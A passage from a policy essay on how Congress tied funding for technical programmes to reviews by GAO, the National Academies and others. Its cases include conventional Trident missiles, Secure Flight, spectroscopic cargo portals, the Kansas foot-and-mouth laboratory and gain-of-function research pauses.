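Congress gave the programme more than the administration requested in each of its first three years. That changed in 2007, after the Democrats had taken control of both chambers. But Hobson, a Republican, had already warned in November 2006 that he would withdraw his support if the Energy Department did not seriously reduce the weapons complex.

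JASON had a clearer effect on research than on the warhead. The law that removed the warhead's funding also ordered work on certifying warheads in general, including improvements to peer review, computer models and the understanding of security features, much as JASON had recommended. For fiscal 2009, NNSA asked for $10 million to answer JASON's questions through the replacement programme. The House Armed Services Committee moved the same amount to the general certification work and told NNSA to answer the questions through that work instead. Congress could then learn whether a replacement warhead was certifiable without continuing to develop a particular one.

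The Obama administration cancelled the programme in 2009. Its budget office said that the warhead was inconsistent with the President's commitment to move towards a world without nuclear weapons. That objection would have applied even if the warhead had been sure to be certified.

### A missile that looks nuclear

In 2006 the Pentagon proposed putting conventional warheads on some of the Navy's submarine-launched Trident missiles. Each submarine would carry two of these missiles alongside its nuclear ones. A President could then hit a terrorist meeting or a missile about to launch almost anywhere in the world within about an hour, without using a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon requested $127 million for the plan for fiscal 2007.

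Russia could detect a Trident launch but could not tell whether the missile's warhead was nuclear. Russian leaders might have only minutes to decide whether they were under nuclear attack, and on some routes the missile would pass over Russia. They had faced a similar problem in January 1995, when their radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. In May 2006 Vladimir Putin warned that launching a conventional ballistic missile could provoke a full-scale nuclear response.

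The Pentagon's supporters answered that nobody would begin a nuclear war against Russia with one or two missiles. The United States could also warn Moscow before a launch and let Russian officials inspect the conventional missiles in peacetime. Opponents doubted that a warning would arrive in time or that Russia would believe it during a crisis. If Russia got used to such warnings, they might also provide cover for a real attack.

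Congress provided $20 million for research and refused the rest. It asked the Secretaries of Defense and State to explain how they would prevent a mistaken nuclear response, and it asked the National Academies for a parallel review of the whole idea, including that risk.

In an interim letter in May 2007, the Academies' committee recommended that Congress pay for further development and testing of the conventional Trident but hold back money for full production and deployment. In November Congress instead refused the Navy's entire new request of about $175 million and put $100 million into a shared account for research on several kinds of fast, long-range conventional weapons.

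The final report came out in August 2008. For a strike with one to four missiles, the committee judged the risk of a nuclear response to be very low and thought the United States could reduce it further by consulting other countries in advance. It judged that the benefits of a small conventional force outweighed this risk, but it was more cautious about large attacks. It also noted that some ambiguity would always remain, since any of the alternative weapons could in principle carry a nuclear warhead. Congress still did not fund the conventional Trident.

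This is the easiest of the three cases to judge, because Congress did not follow the course the reviewers recommended. Congress may have been right. "Very low" was a judgement about how foreign leaders would behave in a few frightening minutes, which nobody, including weapons engineers, could test. As with the reactor at Kalkar, legislators also had to decide how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous disaster, and the Academies had no special authority on that question.

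Much of the money in the shared account went to gliders, which separate from their rocket and fly to the target on a lower, flatter path than a ballistic missile. Supporters argued that Russia would be less likely to mistake them for a nuclear attack. Congress had expressed fear of such a mistake before the Academies began work, and that fear probably did more to encourage the choice of gliders than anything in the committee's report.

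## Airline and cargo screening systems, 2003–2011

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States government began developing systems to detect terrorists among airline passengers and nuclear material in cargo. These systems would do the same job thousands of times a day, so testers could count at least some of their mistakes, which nobody could do for a missile defence. Congress withheld deployment money from an airline screening system and a cargo detector until officials or auditors judged how well they worked. It had also attached a much weaker condition to a Pentagon research programme in 2003.

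### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, a programme to develop software that would search travel, financial and other records for signs that somebody was preparing an attack. Civil liberties groups on the left and right feared that the government would end up searching everyone's private records.

In February 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that would cut off research money for the Pentagon's programme after 90 days unless three senior officials had sent Congress a report on its spending, likely effectiveness and effects on privacy. The President could waive the cutoff by certifying that the report was not practicable in time and that stopping the research would endanger national security. The amendment also required a new law for most uses of the system inside the United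 States.

This was a delivery condition, and the Pentagon met it on 20 May, just within the deadline, and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. In July the Senate voted to cut off the money anyway. Later that month senators publicized a plan from the same DARPA office for an online market where traders could bet on events such as assassinations, and the office's head, John Poindexter, resigned in August. The defence appropriations act signed on 30 September ended the programme but allowed some of its tools to be kept for foreign intelligence work.

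The Senate voted before the betting market became a scandal, so the scandal cannot be the whole explanation. The report kept the research legal for about four more months but did not persuade the programme's opponents. The requirement for a new law before domestic use was probably the more valuable protection.

### Ten conditions for Secure Flight

In the early 2000s, airlines compared passengers' names with the government's watch lists. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wanted to take over with a system called CAPPS II, which would also use commercial databases to confirm who passengers were and give each a risk rating. Congress barred TSA from deploying the system until GAO had reported on eight issues. In February 2004, GAO found that TSA had dealt with only one, by setting up an oversight board. TSA dropped CAPPS II that summer and replaced it with Secure Flight.

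Section 522 of the homeland security appropriations act for fiscal 2005 then barred spending to deploy Secure Flight, except as a test, until GAO reported that:

1. passengers whom the system delayed or kept off a flight could appeal and correct wrong information;
2. errors in the databases would not produce a large number of false matches;
3. TSA had stress-tested the search tools, shown that they were accurate, and shown that the system could predict which passengers might be a threat;
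4. the Secretary of Homeland Security had set up an internal oversight board;
5. TSA had built in enough safeguards against abuse;
6. substantial security measures protected the system from hackers;
7. TSA had adopted policies for effective oversight of how staff used the system;
8. the system's technical design raised no specific privacy concerns;
9. TSA had adapted the system for states with unusual air travel needs, such as Alaska;
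10. TSA had appropriate cost estimates, spending plans and programme plans.

Several of these conditions require only that a board, policy or plan exist. The second and third concern performance, but Congress set no numerical thresholds. American airlines carried roughly two million passengers a day, so a false match for one passenger in a thousand would have stopped about 2,000 people daily, and the act left unclear whether that was "a large number".

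The clause let GAO decide whether the money could be spent. This was the same constitutional weakness that had led President Bush to call the CAPPS II version advisory. Congress later required the Secretary to certify the ten conditions as well.

In March 2005 GAO again found that TSA had finished only the oversight board. GAO (2005) reported that TSA had not completed basic documents, such as the system's requirements, or designed the procedures for its stress tests. That summer GAO also found that TSA's contractors had collected commercial data about passengers, which TSA had not disclosed in its public privacy notices. TSA suspended the programme in early 2006 to rework it.

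The new version dropped the commercial databases and the risk ratings, and compared only a passenger's name, date of birth and sex with the watch lists. The date of birth helped distinguish suspects from the many innocent travellers who shared their names. These changes made several of the conditions easier to meet, because TSA no longer had to show that the system's risk predictions were accurate. Congress had pushed TSA in this direction by banning work on algorithms that rated the risk of passengers who were not on a watch list.

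The Department of Homeland Security certified in September 2008 that TSA had met all ten conditions. GAO initially found that TSA had generally not achieved five of them and had not shown that the system was ready to operate, according to Nextgov's *GAO on board with Secure Flight plans* (2010). In late January 2009, after further work, GAO found that TSA had generally achieved six, had achieved three provided it finished planned work, and had not achieved one. GAO considered this enough for initial operations, and TSA began screening passengers on a few airlines that month.

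By April 2009, GAO considered nine of the ten conditions generally achieved. The last, on cost and schedule estimates, was not met until April 2010. By the end of 2010, Secure Flight covered all airlines flying to, from or within the United States.

The system therefore went live with four of the ten conditions not fully met, although GAO (2009) described all ten as requirements for becoming operational. The reviews still made a difference, since TSA did more of the work after GAO disagreed with the department's September declaration that it was complete. But the condition cannot have caused all of the long delay, because TSA had no working system to deploy for much of that time.

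GAO also had to decide what the conditions meant. It identified "key activities" for each one and checked whether TSA had carried them out in line with federal guidance and good practice. *GAO moves the goalposts to “approve” Secure Flight*, published by the right-to-travel campaign group Papers, Please!, complained that these definitions were very different from what Congress had meant. The complaint has some merit on the right of appeal. GAO accepted the appeals process in 2009, but in 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the process for people on the No Fly List violated their constitutional right to due process, partly because the government would not tell them why they were on it. An auditor can check that an appeals office exists and follows its procedures without determining whether those procedures are fair.

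### How a portal detects uranium

The clause on cargo detectors used one standard instead of ten. Customs and Border Protection screens trucks and shipping containers as they move slowly between two radiation detectors, which together form a portal. In the older portals, gamma rays from radioactive material strike large sheets of a plastic called polyvinyl toluene and produce flashes of light. If the portal counts many more flashes than usual, it sounds an alarm.

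The plastic is cheap and reliable but gives little information about the energy of each gamma ray, so the portal cannot distinguish uranium from naturally radioactive cargo such as granite or cat litter. A truck that sets off an alarm goes to secondary screening, where it passes through another portal and an officer examines it with a handheld device that can identify the source. At the port of Los Angeles and Long Beach, up to 600 loads a day went to secondary screening.

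The advanced spectroscopic portal was supposed to detect and identify a radioactive source in one step. Most versions used sodium iodide crystals, in which the brightness of a flash indicates the energy of the gamma ray more accurately. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. The strongest from uranium-235 is at 186 kiloelectronvolts, while potassium in granite produces one at 1,461. Software compares the measured energies with known patterns to classify the load as dangerous or harmless.

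Smugglers can make uranium harder to detect by shielding it with metal, which absorbs much of its fairly weak radiation. They can also mask it by packing it with harmless radioactive goods, whose signal hides the uranium's.

The new portals cost about $822,000 each over their lifetime, compared with $308,000 for the old ones, according to *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (Aloise 2009), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee. To justify the extra cost, the new portals had to find more smuggled material, stop fewer trucks that carried none, or both.

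### "A significant increase in operational effectiveness"

The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, part of Homeland Security, developed the new portals. In its 2006 cost-benefit analysis, the office assumed that they would identify highly enriched uranium 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it was masked. But in tests in Nevada in 2005, the best three systems had identified unmasked uranium only 70 to 88 per cent of the time. With masked uranium, the rates for the three manufacturers' systems were 53, 45 and 17 per cent, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *The Science of Security, Parts I and II* (2010). The office said it expected to reach 95 per cent eventually.

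In July 2006 the department nevertheless announced contracts worth an estimated $1.2 billion. It planned to deploy 80 portals quickly and about 1,400 eventually. That October, in the appropriations act for fiscal 2007, Congress barred the department from obligating the year's money for full-scale procurement until the Secretary certified "that a significant increase in operational effectiveness will be achieved".

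This was a finding condition, and Congress tightened it over the next three years without defining the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program* traces the changes. From fiscal 2008, the Secretary had to consult the National Academy of Sciences before certifying the portals, and had to certify them separately for primary and secondary screening. The fiscal 2010 act extended the restriction to procurement money in "this or any other Act".

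The department supplied the definition itself, in a memorandum of less than two pages that the detection office, Customs and the department's management signed in July 2008. To qualify for primary screening, the new portals had to:

- detect material usable in a bomb at least as often as the old portals did when nothing masked it;
- detect and identify it more often than the existing equipment did when natural radioactivity masked it;
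- detect medical and industrial sources at least as often as the old portals did;
- send at least 80 per cent fewer harmlessly radioactive trucks to secondary screening.

To qualify for secondary screening, the cargo systems had to misidentify bomb material at most half as often as the handheld devices did, and let officers clear trucks faster on average.

GAO thought the criteria set a low bar, because a new portal could qualify for primary screening without detecting any more unmasked bomb material than the old one. Where the criteria did require better detection, they set no minimum improvement, so a rise from 50 per cent to 51 would have been enough. The detection office answered that the old portals should already detect some threats every time, which left no room for improvement on those threats. That is a fair defence as far as those threats go, but it also weakens the case for spending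 more than twice as much on a replacement.

The department stood to gain if the portals passed, and it could change the test. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that any Secretary could have rewritten the memorandum. The criterion that the portals failed was the requirement for 80 per cent fewer referrals, which was looser than what the office had promised. Its director had told Congress in 2007 that the new portals would reduce the nearly 600 daily alarms at Long Beach to 20 or 25, a cut of about 96 per cent. The memorandum would have allowed 120.

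### Tests tuned to the product

The department wanted to approve the portals in 2007, after new trials in Nevada early that year. But GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2007) found that the detection office had let the manufacturers practise on most of the materials used in the formal tests and adjust their systems to recognize them, an advantage the portals would not have against real smugglers. The testers also used too little masking material to find the portals' limits. They did not follow Customs' normal procedure with the handheld devices, which handicapped the equipment the new portals were competing with.

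The office strongly disputed GAO's criticism. A review team appointed by the department found no bias in the results, but called parts of the process "not ideal" and said that nobody had yet done independent operational testing. Even if nobody intends to cheat, a test on familiar material cannot show how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar material.

GAO also objected that the office's report on a second set of tests from 2007 compared detectors with one another. The tests were meant to find weaknesses in the software and included too few runs to support such comparisons.

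The next round of tests, in 2008, was much better. The contractors took no part in running them, and Customs officers operated the handheld devices as they would at a port. The new portals' advantage looked narrow. They detected certain nuclear materials better than the old ones did when the shielding was light, close to the level that government guidance used for setting the detectors. Both kinds often found the material when there was somewhat less shielding and had difficulty when there was somewhat more.

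Energy Department officials told GAO that they had based the shielding level in the guidance on what the old plastic detectors could detect, and had not analysed what smugglers could do. The new portals therefore performed best against a threat that officials had defined by the limits of the old ones. GAO also wanted the Department of Homeland Security to compare the new portals with old ones running improved software, which its nuclear detection office had not yet paid to develop, but the department refused.

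### What the Academies' committee criticized

The National Research Council began its study in April 2008, when the detection office wanted a report in just over four months. Testing delays gave the council's committee time to issue an interim report, *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals for Screening Cargo* (2009). It proposed a different way of testing, because there are far too many combinations of nuclear material, shielding, cargo and weather to try them all with real trucks. The committee wanted the office to build a computer model of the detectors, correct it with physical tests, and then use it to choose the most informative tests to run next.

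The office preferred simpler simulations, which added the recorded signal of a threat to a recording of ordinary cargo. These simulations test how the software handles a known signal, but they cannot predict what the detector would record from an arrangement that nobody has measured. The office replied that it had "followed the spirit" of the advice and that the portals had performed in controlled tests much as it had predicted. It did not plan to finish even the simpler simulations before certification.

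The committee's final letter, the National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011), showed how the office's summary score could mislead. The office averaged all its test runs with a given nuclear source, however many runs it had made at each thickness of shielding. The committee invented figures like these to show the problem:

| Iron shield (cm) | Runs | Correct, new portal | Correct, handheld |
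|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 24 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The new portal is right in 33 of 51 runs, or 65 per cent. Adding nine successful runs with no shield would raise its score to 70 per cent, while adding nine runs with 24 centimetres of iron would lower it to 55 per cent, even though the detector is the same. A more useful summary is that the portal tolerates about 8 centimetres more iron than the handheld device. An analyst can then ask whether a smuggler could easily add that much iron, and whether an X-ray machine would detect it.

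In a related error, the office's cost-benefit analysis gave plutonium no weight because both systems detected it perfectly. Suppose, with invented detection rates, that the new portal catches uranium 80 per cent of the time and the old equipment 50 per cent, while both always catch plutonium. If 95 per cent of smugglers carry plutonium, the new portal stops 99 per cent of them and the old equipment 97.5 per cent. Ignoring plutonium would make the gap appear to be 30 percentage points instead of 1.5. The committee also found results stated to three significant figures when the inputs justified one at most.

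The most practical criticism was that the office had left out a cheap alternative. At the committee's suggestion, the office gave Sandia laboratory the raw measurements officers had taken with handheld devices in the 2008 tests. Sandia ran them through better software that the department already owned. With this software, the old devices did much better and in some cases appeared to outperform the new portals, although most of those differences were within the margin of error. A handheld device cost about $27,000 over its life, while the committee put the cost of a new portal at about $1.2 million, including ten years of operation.

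The office reasonably objected that an officer with a handheld device has to find the right spot on a large container and may not be able to reach it, whereas a portal scans the whole load. The upgraded software also needed a person to prepare the data. The committee accepted both points. It said the office should have included the option in its analysis, but did not claim that the handheld device was better.

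### Three attempts at the ports

Customs ran the field tests at border crossings in Detroit and Laredo and at seaports in Long Beach and New York. Officers kept using the old portals alongside the new ones, so a failure in the new portals would not let dangerous cargo through. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) describes the three attempts.

In the first test, in January and February 2009, the new portals sent more trucks to secondary screening than the old ones did. Customs stopped the test after about two weeks. The detection office responded by raising the level of radiation needed to trigger an alarm, which reduces false alarms but can also let more real threats through.

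In July and August the revised portals referred about 70 per cent fewer trucks than the old ones, less than the required 80 per cent reduction. Most of the remaining referrals were false alarms for material usable in a bomb, which forced officers to take extra precautions and might have led them to ignore such alarms. One portal shut down without any warning. If officers had been relying on it alone, they would have let unscreened cargo into the country.

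In February 2010 Janet Napolitano, the Homeland Security Secretary, gave up on using the portals for primary screening. The detection office said that they had met the criteria for secondary screening "by wide margins". Secondary screening needed far fewer portals, so the expected cost fell from $2–3 billion to about $350 million. But the original economic argument depended on sending fewer trucks to secondary screening, and the portals would no longer do that.

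The third attempt, in October and November 2010, covered only secondary screening. The portals failed 6 of Customs' 10 criteria for completing the field tests. Some would not start in the morning or run for a full day, and direct sunlight interfered with them. They also raised so many false warnings of possible masking that traffic backed up and Customs sometimes had to suspend testing.

Warren Stern, who now headed the detection office, told Congress in July 2011 that the department would not seek certification. He named the Academies' report as one of the main factors, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011). He also argued that the market had changed because companies now sold similar portals. Stern conceded that the old plastic portals would never identify nuclear material as well as spectroscopic ones, and he expected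 the country to have a spectroscopic system eventually. Napolitano formally notified Congress of the cancellation that October.

GAO welcomed the decision but found part of the reasoning poorly supported. The board overseeing the programme had concluded that the portals were unsuitable because Customs could not keep trucks to an average of two miles an hour. When GAO asked for data supporting this conclusion, the office had none. A year later, the office's acting director testified that weigh stations could keep trucks to that speed.

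### Why the money stayed frozen

By 2011 the department had spent about $230 million and had only 13 portals. The condition covered only full-scale procurement, so it did not prevent this, but it probably prevented a much larger mistake. The department had contracts and a deployment plan before Congress acted, and 1,400 portals at $822,000 each would have cost about $1.15 billion. The detection office could also abandon a bad purchase without such pressure, as it did in 2007 when it cancelled the purchase of another cargo scanner, which used X-ray-like images to look for dense nuclear material, and turned the project into research. But in 2010 it was still insisting that existing tests of the portals showed a significant increase in effectiveness.

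The wording of the clause alone cannot explain the result. President Reagan had certified the Bigeye bomb despite similar criticism of its tests, and a determined Secretary could have certified the portals. Napolitano had not started the programme, which may have made it easier for her to stop it. Customs also had a strong reason to resist, since its officers would have had to handle every false alarm. Customs had signed the department's criteria and ran the field tests, so the detection office was not evaluating its own work at the most important stage.

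Comparing the new system with existing equipment also helped, because Customs could count how many trucks each one stopped without anyone having to define how safe a port should be. But the comparison could exaggerate the new system's advantage if the older equipment wasn't performing as well as it could, so GAO and the Academies kept asking about better software for the plastic portals and handheld devices.

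Testing could continue for as long as trucks kept arriving, and each round revealed faults the last had missed. But the field tests were much better at measuring false alarms than missed threats, because Customs could not hide bomb material in commercial cargo. Evidence about missed threats came from Nevada, where testers could try only a few arrangements. The portals failed on the part of the standard that was easiest to measure. If they had sent 80 per cent fewer trucks to secondary screening and started reliably each morning, the department might have certified them despite having much less evidence about how well they found a hidden bomb.

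Outsiders could use the raw data to run their own tests as well as to criticize the office's conclusions. Sandia could test new software on old measurements without another trip to Nevada, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had a tool that replayed recorded signals to show how a portal would have behaved with different settings. The contracts required a standard data format for this purpose. But at least one manufacturer's software also relied on information in a separate file, so nobody could reproduce its results from the standard file alone.

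Homeland Security was the customer for the portals and Congress controlled its money, so the manufacturers could not get them installed at American border crossings by finding another investor. About $78 million that Congress had appropriated to buy the portals was still uncommitted in June 2009, and the detection office requested no new procurement money for the next two years.

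## High-containment laboratories and pathogen research, 2009–2026

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to build a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth and other livestock diseases. In October 2009 Congress barred the department from committing that year's construction money until the National Academies had reviewed a study of the risks. The Academies were still reviewing the department's cargo portals at the time.

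Congress has not set a similar condition on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Presidents have paused funding for that work on their own authority, and a bill in Congress would give a standing board the power to refuse funding.

### A virus among the cattle

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads very fast among cattle and pigs, and a country with an outbreak loses much of its meat export trade. The United States has been free of it since 1929. The law keeps the live virus off the mainland unless the Agriculture Secretary permits it, so government scientists began studying it on Plum Island, off Long Island, in 1954. By the 2000s the laboratory there was ageing and could not handle the viruses that need the strictest containment, such as Nipah and Hendra, which infect both animals and people.

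The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility was to replace the animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility* gives the Department of Homeland Security's cost estimate as $725 million. By 2012 the figure was $1.14 billion, according to the Kansas City public radio station KCUR (2012). The site was on the Kansas State University campus, and about a tenth of the nation's cattle lived within 200 miles. GAO's *Biological Research* reports that the department's own ranking of possible sites rated the overall risk as low on Plum Island and moderate at every mainland site. GAO also criticized how the department had modelled the spread of foot-and-mouth virus by wind.

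Section 560 of the homeland security appropriations act for fiscal 2010, which the National Research Council reprints, froze the act's money for construction on the mainland until 30 days after the later of two deliveries to the appropriations committees:

- the department's assessment of the risks at the Kansas site, together with the results of the Academies' review of it;
- a report on how the government would issue the permit for live virus, with plans for responding to an escape.

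This was a delivery condition, so even if the Academies had called the assessment worthless, the money would have become available a month later. Their committee's task was limited to judging whether the assessment was adequate and valid, and it was therefore not allowed to say whether the laboratory would be safe.

The department had intended the assessment to cover little beyond the airborne spread of foot-and-mouth virus. During planning, the committee persuaded it to add other pathogens and other escape routes, including waste water and contaminated objects.

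### How a small yearly risk became 70 per cent

In July 2010 the department described the laboratory's risk as extremely low compared with the risk of the virus reaching the country some other way. It had not estimated that other risk, so the comparison meant little. It had also reported its results as annual figures, without calculating the risk over the building's intended 50-year life.

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) used the department's own estimates to calculate a nearly 70 per cent chance over 50 years that an escape would infect animals outside the laboratory. The resulting outbreak would cost between $9 billion and $50 billion.

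The committee combined several escape routes, but a single constant yearly risk shows how the compounding works. If the chance of an escape is 2.4 per cent a year, the chance of getting through one year without an escape is 97.6 per cent. The chance of getting through 50 such years is 0.976 multiplied by itself 50 times:

> Chance of no escape in 50 years = 0.976^50 ≈ 0.30
>
> Chance of at least one escape = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

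At the same yearly rate, the chance of an escape is about 21 per cent over 10 years and 45 per cent over 25. These figures assume a constant risk, but the risk would fall if a laboratory learned from its near misses and rise if it put off maintenance.

The virus was most likely to escape with a worker, who could carry it out on boots, clothing or equipment, or breathe it in while working without a respirator and later breathe it out near a cow.

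Neither of the Academies' two committees made its own risk estimate, though people often credited the 70 per cent figure to the Academies, as KCUR did in 2012. The 2010 committee thought the true figure could well be higher. The department had not accounted for the daily washing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air, or for the university's veterinary clinics next door, where sick animals came and went. Its plan for containing an outbreak relied on finding and killing 120 to 720 infected herds a day, which the committee did not believe was possible. The designers had also omitted backup air filters, partly to save money. The committee still agreed that the country needed such a laboratory.

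### A second condition and a much smaller number

Section 560 would soon have allowed the department to start building, but Congress responded to the review by adding a new condition in April 2011. Section 1647 of that year's spending act, which the National Research Council also reprinted, exempted the new money from section 560. The new section barred construction until the department had completed half the design work and submitted a revised assessment that explained how to reduce the risks significantly and addressed the shortcomings the Academies had found.

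A separate subsection required the Academies to review the revised version. An overview of the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* says that construction money had to wait for this second review, but the section itself contains no such condition. It also doesn't specify who would decide whether the department had addressed the shortcomings, so in practice the department could decide for itself.

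The revised assessment, finished in February 2012, covered 142 events that might release the virus, including earthquakes and tornadoes. It put their combined chance at 0.11 per cent over 50 years, or about 1 in 46,000 a year. That is roughly 1,100 times lower than the 2.4 per cent a year in the example above.

Some of the reduction in estimated risk may have been real. The first assessment had used a design that was 15 per cent complete, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Threats to U.S. Food and Animal Agriculture*, and by 2012 the design was 65 per cent complete and included a structure strengthened against tornadoes. The second committee thought these plans appeared sound and in line with international standards, but in the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* it judged the new risk assessment "technically inadequate in critical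 respects".

Its main complaint was about how the department treated human error. In 2010 everyone had agreed that staff mistakes were the most likely cause of an escape. Now the department found that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than everyday operations, which implies that staff would release it about once in a million years. In at least one scenario the department had assumed, with little justification, that its workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similar workers elsewhere. Foot-and-mouth virus had escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England as recently as 2007, and in 1978 it had infected animals kept outside the laboratory on Plum Island.

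Slightly optimistic estimates also compound when they are multiplied together. In an invented example, a worker has a 1 in 100 chance of picking up the virus in a year, the shower on the way out fails to remove it 1 time in 100, and the worker then has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting a cow. The chance of all three is one in a million. If each chance is really 1 in 10, the answer is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher, although no single correction looks dramatic. The events may also be connected, as with the shutdown systems at Kalkar. A worker who skimps on the shower may also ignore the rule about staying away from livestock.

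The committee also found mistakes that overstated the risk. The department had used the wrong kind of ground shaking for a low building, which raised the earthquake hazard perhaps twentyfold, and had assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the virus available. So the assessment probably overstated the danger from natural hazards and understated the danger from people. The committee admitted that few comparable laboratories existed to check any estimate against, which is the best defence of the department's figures but also a reason not to state a risk as precisely as 1 in 46,000.

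### How the laboratory got its money

When the second review came out in June 2012, the project's more immediate problem was its budget. Congress had provided $50 million of the $150 million requested for that year, too little to begin the main building. In his next budget, President Obama cut the construction money and ordered a reassessment of the project's cost, safety and alternatives, according to dvm360's *NBAF laboratory construction delayed as feds cut funding*. Kansas kept the project going by authorizing $45.4 million in bonds.

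The department asked the Academies for a different study, comparing the Kansas plan with a smaller laboratory and with continued use of Plum Island. That report, in July 2012, supported building a laboratory that could hold large animals under the strictest containment, and found Plum Island inadequate. Congress then provided $404 million for fiscal 2014 and $300 million for fiscal 2015. Neither section 560 nor section 1647 applied to this money, because each covered only the funds in its own act. Work on the main building began in 2015, although nobody had settled whether the lifetime risk was closer to 70 per cent or to 0.11 per cent.

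The reviews probably made the laboratory safer, or at least made its designers work harder on containment. They could not stop it, and a stricter clause might not have stopped it either, because the strictness of a numerical limit depends on who calculates the risk. If Congress had required the Homeland Security Secretary to find that the risk of an escape was below 1 per cent over 50 years, the department's own estimate would have met the requirement, since it was about one-ninth of that limit.

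The Agriculture Department took over the laboratory and held an opening ceremony in May 2023. In fiscal 2026, some of the laboratory's repair money was still on hold pending the spending plan that OMB had demanded.

### The pause of 2014

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, funded both projects. Researchers call this gain-of-function work, although the term also covers many harmless experiments. Supporters said the results would show which mutations to watch for in wild birds and help with vaccines. Critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic, or that somebody would use the published method to make the virus.

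In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. It asked scientists whose experiments already had public or private funding to pause them voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

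Congress had no part in the pause. It gives NIH money for broad areas of research, so NIH could refuse a bird flu experiment and fund something else without withholding money Congress had ordered it to spend. Because no statute was needed, the White House could act within days, but it could also end the pause at any time.

NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Scientists' estimates of the chance of causing a pandemic differed even more than the figures for Kansas. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby put it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year a laboratory did such work. Fouchier calculated less than once in tens of billions of years for his own laboratory. Gryphon mostly avoided the dispute by estimating how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than a natural one in the same laboratory.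 There was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes for it to do much better.

Gryphon concluded that only a small part of the research could significantly increase the risk of a pandemic. The government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity agreed. In May 2016 it recommended that only experiments expected to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent should get extra review before being funded.

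The health department adopted a framework along these lines in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The framework required NIH to identify such proposals and send them to a departmental committee for advice, but NIH still made the final decision. The studies shaped the new rules but did not determine whether the research would resume, since the government had presented the pause as temporary from the start and ending it did not require a favourable finding.

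### Who decides what counts as dangerous

The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. Defenders of the system could say that very dangerous experiments were rare. Critics replied that NIH chose the projects on scientific grounds and then also decided which of them anyone else would review.

A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit group, became their main example. It paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH decided the work fell outside the pause, on condition that the researchers stop and report to the agency if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.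 But the episode showed that a safeguard could depend on how one agency read a proposal and on whether the grantee was willing to report results that might halt its work.

In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern, including China, and no scientific review could lift the ban. The executive branch continued to set the rules for work elsewhere. A policy it published in May 2024 covered many more pathogens than the 2017 framework and required reviews by both the researcher's institution and the funding agency. The most dangerous work also required departmental review.

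President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such research in the United States until the White House science office revised or replaced the 2024 policy, which it was supposed to do within 120 days. NIH then identified dozens of projects that might be affected, some of them on tuberculosis. The 120 days ran out in September 2025 without a new policy. Until one takes effect, researchers must follow both the suspension and the 2024 policy.

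The 2025 pause is similar in form to the 2014 pause, but it covers more research and carries heavier penalties. Grantees who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The science office's delay has kept the research suspended, much as a late report can keep money frozen under a funding condition, but in this case the President could end the suspension by signing an order.

### A board that could refuse the money

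The Risky Research Review Act would take the funding decision away from the funding agencies. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced it in July 2024. A Senate committee approved it that September, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, introduced a House version in March 2025. That version has apparently not become law, and it will also lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

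The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency within the executive branch. No agency could award money for high-risk life sciences research without the board's approval. In effect, this would be a permanent finding condition on all such grants, regardless of which year's appropriation funded them.

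The President would appoint nine members: an executive director with a scientific background, five other life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years. No more than four could have past or present ties to any of the listed bodies, including the Defense Department and the part of NIH that funds most infectious disease research. The President could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

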